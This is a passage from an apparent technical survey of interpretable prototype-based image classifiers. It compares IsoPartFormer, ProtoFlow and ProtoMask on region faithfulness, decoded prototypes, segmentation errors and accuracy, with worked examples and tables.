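|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 0.019 / 0.070 | 0.036 / 0.266 |
| DINOv2 | 0.032 / 0.062 | 0.018 / 0.265 |
| CLIP | 0.025 / 0.062 | 0.040 / 0.272 |
| MAE | 0.033 / 0.040 | 0.061 / 0.241 |

Across the seven backbones that allowed both methods, early masking multiplied specificity by 1.2 to 3.7 on birds and by 4 to 15 on faces. These backbones had no prototypes attached, so the leakage is already present in the features that a part-prototype network starts from.

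To prevent this, Aniraj and colleagues use one transformer to find the parts and a second to encode each part separately. When attributes are predicted from isolated parts, average precision falls only slightly on birds, from 34.7 to 34.2 per cent, but on faces it falls from 72.0 to 63.5 per cent. Adding the two transformers' predictions raises precision above the original level on both, but it also brings back the leakage, because the first transformer still mixes information from across the whole image.

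On chest X-rays, they measured how often the part that best predicted a disease overlapped the area a radiologist had marked. The two-stage model raised this from 58 to 76 per cent. But even a slight overlap counts, and the two-stage model's parts are also larger, so some of the gain may come from their size.

### IsoPartFormer

Tomczyk and colleagues built a classifier, IsoPartFormer, whose design makes it region-faithful:

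1. It separates the object from the background and divides it into six parts, without using any part annotations.
2. It runs each part through the transformer alone, with positions measured from the part's own centre.
3. It also runs each of the 15 pairs of parts through the last four blocks together.
4. It compares every part and every pair with a prototype for the same part or pair in each class, and adds up the results.

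A part's contribution to the score of a class is

s · w · (cos(f, P) − 1)

where f is the part's vector, P is the prototype, cos is the cosine similarity, w is the share of the object that the part covers and s is a learned scale. A perfect match contributes 0 and anything else a negative number, so the explanation shows how much better the part fits the predicted class than the next three classes. Suppose s is 50 and a part covers 30 per cent of the bird. If its similarity to the predicted class is 0.9, it contributes −1.5. If its similarity to each of the three rivals is 0.8, it contributes −3.0 to them, so the part gives the predicted class a lead of 1.5.

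Pair terms have the same form. They let the classifier use combinations, such as a dark head with a pale wing, while showing the user that the evidence came from both parts. They add 0.8 points of accuracy on birds and 2.9 points on the quarter of photographs where single parts are most ambiguous. The class score is exactly the sum of the part and pair terms.

Isolation lowers accuracy on birds, aircraft and cars by 0.7 to 3.2 points compared with the same model using full attention. On birds, the largest version reaches 91.9 per cent instead of 92.6, which is still higher than any of the audited classifiers, even with their leakage. It needs about 3.5 times as much computation as a single pass of its backbone, mostly to find the parts.

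To test the explanations, Tomczyk and colleagues removed one part at a time and compared the effect with the contribution shown in the explanation. The rank correlation, which is 1 when both put the parts in the same order, was 0.94 for IsoPartFormer and at most 0.34 for the audited classifiers. IsoPartFormer's correlation is high partly by design, because removing a part deletes its own terms and leaves the raw values of the others unchanged, so the effect follows almost directly from the displayed numbers. The low values for the audited classifiers are more informative, because they mean users can't rely on the displayed contributions to predict the effect of removing a part.

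In a transplant experiment, one part of a bird was replaced with the same part from the species that the classifier ranked second. With full attention, the transplanted part still favoured the original species in 86 per cent of cases, because it absorbed information from the rest of the original bird. With isolated parts, it did so in 3 per cent.

The guarantee assumes that the parts are fixed, but IsoPartFormer finds them from the whole image. When Tomczyk and colleagues recomputed the parts after each removal, the correlation fell from 0.93 to 0.62. Pasting in the background of another photograph changed 21.5 per cent of predictions, because it altered the crop and the outline of the bird. So pixels outside a part can still affect its evidence by changing where the part is. However, the shapes of the parts do not seem to reveal the species. With every part painted in the mean colour, the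 part terms identified 0.7 per cent of the birds, compared with 0.5 per cent expected from guessing.

IsoPartFormer also shows what a prototype represents less exactly than ProtoPNet does. It illustrates each learned prototype with the closest training parts instead of replacing the prototype with one of them, as ProtoPNet does. *Interpretable Image Classification with Adaptive Prototype-based Vision Transformers* objects to this practice because the closest example can be arbitrarily far from the prototype. In IsoPartFormer, 99.2 per cent of the five closest parts belong to the prototype's own class, which is reassuring but does not measure how close they are.

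### A pilot study with 33 people

Tomczyk and colleagues also asked 33 people to use explanations from IsoPartFormer, ProtoViT, PDiscoFormer and Grad-CAM, a standard heatmap method based on gradients. In one task, participants saw the evidence for four possible species and tried to pick the correct one. They were right in 43.4 per cent of trials with IsoPartFormer, 40.4 per cent with Grad-CAM, 39.4 per cent with ProtoViT and 25.3 per cent with PDiscoFormer. Guessing would give 25 per cent. The difference between IsoPartFormer and PDiscoFormer was the only statistically significant one (p = 0.02, without a correction for multiple comparisons).

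Participants' choices also matched the model's prediction most often with IsoPartFormer, in 51.5 per cent of trials against 46.5 per cent for ProtoViT. But when they had to judge from a single explanation whether the model was right, they did best with Grad-CAM. Their balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates for correct and incorrect predictions, was 64.6 per cent with Grad-CAM and 53.4 per cent with IsoPartFormer, only slightly above the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

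## Invertible networks and segmenting the image first

ProtoPNet's network turns a photograph into feature vectors but cannot turn a feature vector back into pixels. It therefore needs a separate procedure to show a prototype, which enlarges a similarity map into a heatmap. Two models avoid the enlarged map. ProtoFlow uses an invertible network, which can decode a prototype into an image. ProtoMask keeps a one-way network but segments the photograph first, so each feature vector belongs to a known segment.

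### A network that runs backwards

Carmichael, who also led the work on PixPNet, introduced ProtoFlow with Redgrave and colleagues in *This Probably Looks Exactly Like That* (2024). They object that ProtoPNet's network discards information. A ReLU turns both −1 and −5 into 0, for example, so different images can end up with the same feature vector. After projection, a prototype equals the vector of one training patch, but it may also equal the vectors of other patches that look nothing like that one.

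ProtoFlow's network is a normalizing flow, a chain of reversible steps that turns the complicated distribution of real images into a simple one. *Normalizing Flows for Probabilistic Modeling and Inference* (2019), a review of the field, compares the process to fluid flowing through tubes. Suppose an image is a single number x and the flow has one step:

z = (x − 3) / 2

The image x = 7 has the code z = 2. Doubling the code and adding 3 gives back 7, and no other image has the code 2.

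In real flows, a neural network calculates the scale and the shift from values that the step leaves unchanged. Suppose an image has two values, 2 and 5, and the network calculates a scale of 3 and a shift of 1 from the first value. The step keeps the 2 and turns the 5 into 3 × 5 + 1 = 16. To reverse the step, the network calculates the same scale and shift from the 2, and (16 − 1)/3 = 5 recovers the second value. The next step can change the first value.

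ProtoFlow builds on DenseFlow, an existing flow that uses such steps. DenseFlow also adds random noise to the code along the way, much as *Augmented Normalizing Flows* (2020) joins noise to the image and transforms the two together. Because of the noise, one image can have many codes, though each code still decodes to one image. Carmichael and colleagues therefore average over 100 draws of the noise when they test the model.

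A flow also gives the probability density of an image, through the change-of-variables formula:

p(x) = p(z) · |det(∂f/∂x)|

Here f is the whole chain of steps, z = f(x) is the code, and the determinant measures how much f stretches or shrinks the space around x. The step in the example halves all distances, so its determinant is 1/2. If the codes follow a Gaussian with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, their density at z = 2 is 0.242, and the density of images at x = 7 is 0.242 × 1/2 = 0.121.

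### Prototypes as distributions

A ProtoFlow prototype is a Gaussian distribution over codes, with its own mean and its own spread in each dimension. Each class typically has ten of them, combined in a weighted mixture:

p(z | c) = Σ w_k · N(z; μ_k, Σ_k)

To classify an image, the model computes this likelihood for every class and divides each by the total. The determinant is the same for all classes, so it cancels.

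Suppose "bird" has one prototype with a mean of 1 and "car" has one with a mean of 4, both with a standard deviation of 1. For the image with the code 2, the likelihoods are 0.242 and 0.054, so the probability of "bird" is 0.242/0.296, or 82 per cent. Running the step backwards from the bird prototype's mean gives its image, 2 × 1 + 3 = 5. Doing the same from other points in the distribution shows how much variation the prototype covers. ProtoFlow needs no projection step, because any point in the space of codes decodes to an image.

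The table compares its accuracy with ProtoPNet's where Carmichael and colleagues list both.

| Dataset | Image size for ProtoFlow | ProtoFlow | ProtoPNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 28×28 | 99.4% | – |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs, 10 classes) | 32×32 | 91.5% | 84.9% |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs, 100 classes) | 32×32 | 69.8% | – |
| Flowers-102 | 64×64 | 59.8% | – |
| Oxford-IIIT Pet | 64×64 | 53.6% | – |
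| CUB-200-2011, cropped birds | 64×64 | 50.6% | 76.4% |

ProtoFlow is ahead on CIFAR-10 but 26 points behind on birds. Resolution probably explains part of the gap, since the available DenseFlow models accept at most 64×64 pixels, while ProtoPNet used 224×224, about twelve times as many. Carmichael and colleagues also struggled with overfitting on flowers and pets. Flows have historically scaled poorly to large, complex datasets, but according to *The Coupling Within* (2026), this changed with TarFlow, a transformer-based flow from 2025. A newer backbone might therefore narrow the gap.

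The model's probabilities are also somewhat suspect. On the pet images, the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy is 46 points. If all of that gap is overconfidence, its average confidence was over 99 per cent and its accuracy was about 54 per cent.

### What the decoded prototypes look like

Carmichael and colleagues judged the decoded images mostly by eye, and the results depend on how they trained the model. They trained one version with consistency regularization, an extra loss term that encourages the same prediction for two altered copies of an image. On CIFAR-10, the means of this version's prototypes decoded to fairly recognisable pictures, but random samples from the same prototypes decoded to noise. Without the extra term, the means decoded to blurry images and the samples to realistic ones.

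Anyone who saw only the mean images would have preferred the first version without knowing that the region around each mean was mostly noise. Carmichael and colleagues take this as an argument against explaining a prototype by a single point, as ProtoPNet does. The argument is good, and it also applies to showing ProtoFlow's means on their own. In a Gaussian with 3,072 dimensions, one for each colour value in a 32×32 image, a typical sample lies about 55 standard deviations from the mean, so the mean is very atypical. Sampling only near the mean can give cleaner pictures, but they no longer show the prototype's full range.

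Decoding is exact in the sense that the picture corresponds to the code, but a person may still be unable to make sense of the picture.

*This Probably Looks Exactly Like That* also tests the prototypes rather than their pictures. After random noise was added, the most likely prototype stayed the same for 88 per cent of CIFAR-10 images and 95 per cent of CIFAR-100 images. Many prototypes were redundant. Deleting 90 per cent of them on CIFAR-100, which left about one per class instead of ten, lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points.

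### Whole images, not parts

ProtoFlow's prototypes represent whole images, and the model compares the code of the entire photograph with each distribution. Exact decoding therefore shows what a prototype is, but not which part of a test photograph produced the match. If a decoded prototype shows a bird on a branch, the photograph might have matched because of the bird, the branch or the colour of the sky.

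The dimensions of the code are independent under each Gaussian, so the log-likelihood splits exactly into a sum with one term per dimension. But each dimension can depend on every pixel, so the terms do not correspond to places in the photograph.

Carmichael and colleagues write that the receptive field is the full input, and that it "would be inappropriate" to credit some of the pixels to a particular prototype. They still offer a heatmap of parts as an approximation. To make it, they start from the average of all training images, replace one 4×4 block with the same block from the test photograph, and record the likelihood of the result under the prototype. They repeat this for every block and treat the top 5 per cent of pixels in the resulting map as the "part".

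The paper acknowledges that this is another post-hoc explainer. It tests each block on its own, so it would miss a match that requires a beak and an eye together. Also, a blurry average with one sharp block is unlike any real photograph. In the Relevance Ordering Test on CIFAR-10, restoring pixels in the map's order raised the likelihood much faster than restoring them at random. But random order was the only comparison, and images of pure noise already had a high likelihood, which makes them a poor starting point for the test.

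### Cutting the photograph first

ProtoMask, from Meinert, Schlinge and colleagues (2025), in *ProtoMask*, gives up on recovering locations from the features and fixes them beforehand:

1. Run a segmentation model, which outlines objects and their parts. Each outlined area is a mask.
2. Crop the photograph to the smallest rectangle around each mask.
3. Enlarge each crop and run it through a ResNet-50 on its own, which gives one feature vector per crop.
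4. Compare every crop with every prototype, and keep each prototype's highest score for the final layer.

Projection then sets each prototype equal to the vector of one training crop. A user can see that crop beside the winning crop from the test photograph. Neither crop requires a similarity map, because each has one vector instead of a grid of them.

Meinert and colleagues tried two segmentation models. SAM2 can produce masks within masks, such as a head within a bird, while SLIT divides the image into pieces that do not overlap. They used 11 crops per bird photograph with SAM2 and 8 with SLIT. The table gives accuracy in per cent. ProtoMask did not use the datasets' bounding boxes, so the fairest comparison is with the other models' results on uncropped photographs.

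| Model | Birds | Dogs | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoMask, SAM2 | 73.0 | 79.4 | 80.8 |
| ProtoMask, SLIT | 60.1 | 67.7 | 64.7 |
| ProtoPNet, uncropped / cropped | 63.5 / 68.6 | 72.1 / 75.2 | 73.4 / 81.9 |
| PIPNet, uncropped / cropped | 71.8 / 74.4 | 73.7 / 78.0 | 82.2 / 86.2 |

With SAM2, ProtoMask is 7 to 10 points more accurate than the uncropped ProtoPNet. Meinert and colleagues used the same training setup for all the models without optimising it for each one, so the accuracies are lower than they might be. Some of the gain may come from zooming in, since cropping to the whole object also helps ProtoPNet. ProtoMask also has to run the segmentation model, and its backbone once per crop.

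### Parts that turn out to be most of the bird

The interpretability results are less encouraging. Meinert and colleagues drew PRP maps for the five most active prototypes in each bird photograph and measured the highlighted regions. The figures below are percentages, and those for ProtoPNet and PIPNet are for uncropped photographs.

| Measurement | ProtoMask, SAM2 | ProtoMask, SLIT | ProtoPNet | PIPNet |
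|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in location between prototypes | 21.6 | 16.9 | 53.0 | 83.5 |
| Share of the highlighted region on background | 29.6 | 29.5 | 55.7 | 77.2 |
| Share of the bird covered | 42.6 | 42.6 | 21.6 | 9.9 |
| Consistency of body parts | 6.1 | 6.0 | 63.9 | 45.6 |

ProtoMask highlights less background than the other two models. But its prototypes mostly point to the same area, and they have by far the lowest consistency.

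A larger share of the bird in the third row can count for or against the model. Meinert and colleagues mark a larger share as better because it shows a focus on the object. Schlinge and colleagues, who include three of the same researchers, earlier marked a smaller share as better because a prototype of a part should not cover the whole. The reading by Schlinge and colleagues makes more sense for finding where the evidence lies.

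Meinert and colleagues admit that the masks contained no consistent small parts, and that the prototypes represent masks covering a large part of the object. They suspect that the segmentation models found only a few things reliably, such as the entire object. When they tuned SAM2 and SLIT on a sample of birds, masks with the same meaning recurred within a class only about 9 and 7 per cent of the time, respectively.

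### What the crop guarantees

Once the crops are fixed, pixels outside the winning crop cannot affect its score, because the network never receives them. This is region faithfulness for the crop, the same property IsoPartFormer has for its parts.

Like PixPNet's receptive fields, the guarantee does not show which pixels inside the crop mattered. ProtoMask uses PRP maps for that, and they are subject to the same doubts as PRP elsewhere. Meinert and colleagues argue that the crop limits the harm from an inaccurate map, since the map can only be wrong within a region that is already informative. That is true, but it helps little when the region is the whole bird.

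The crop is also a rectangle, even when the mask is not. A tail 140 pixels long and 20 pixels wide, held at 45 degrees, fills only 22 per cent of the rectangle around it. Even if the segmentation is perfect, the network still receives the other 78 per cent, including any branch behind the tail.

Mistakes by the segmentation model lead to further problems:

- A part without a mask cannot produce a match of its own. Meinert and colleagues set the number of crops so that even the smallest would average at least 1 per cent of the photograph, so an eye or a beak will rarely get one.
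- If a mask joins the bird to something else, the crop credits both. Tomczyk and colleagues found this in IsoPartFormer's foreground masks, which sometimes included the feeder or flower that a hummingbird was drinking from.
- If the crop cuts off part of the object, the explanation is still true of what the network received, but the missing evidence is lost. This happened to the wheels of some cars in IsoPartFormer.

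Replacing SAM2 with SLIT as the segmentation model lowers ProtoMask's accuracy by 12 to 16 points. Because the segmentation model processes the whole photograph, a change to the background could move or remove a mask, much as it can alter IsoPartFormer's parts.

### What a user could say about a woodpecker

Suppose both models correctly classify a photograph of a woodpecker on a branch, and a user wants to know where the evidence was. With ProtoFlow, the user knows only that it was somewhere in the photograph. ProtoMask computes each prototype's score from inside a particular rectangle, given how the segmentation model divided the picture. A rectangle that contains only the head rules out the branch, but one that contains the whole bird and its perch rules out only the more distant background.

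ProtoFlow is better than ProtoMask at showing what the photograph was compared with. Its user can decode the prototype and view as many samples as they like, whereas ProtoMask's user sees one training crop, and other crops that look quite different might have the same vector. One could combine the two by encoding each crop with a flow, but if a crop contained both the bird and its perch, the user still couldn't tell which of them produced the match.
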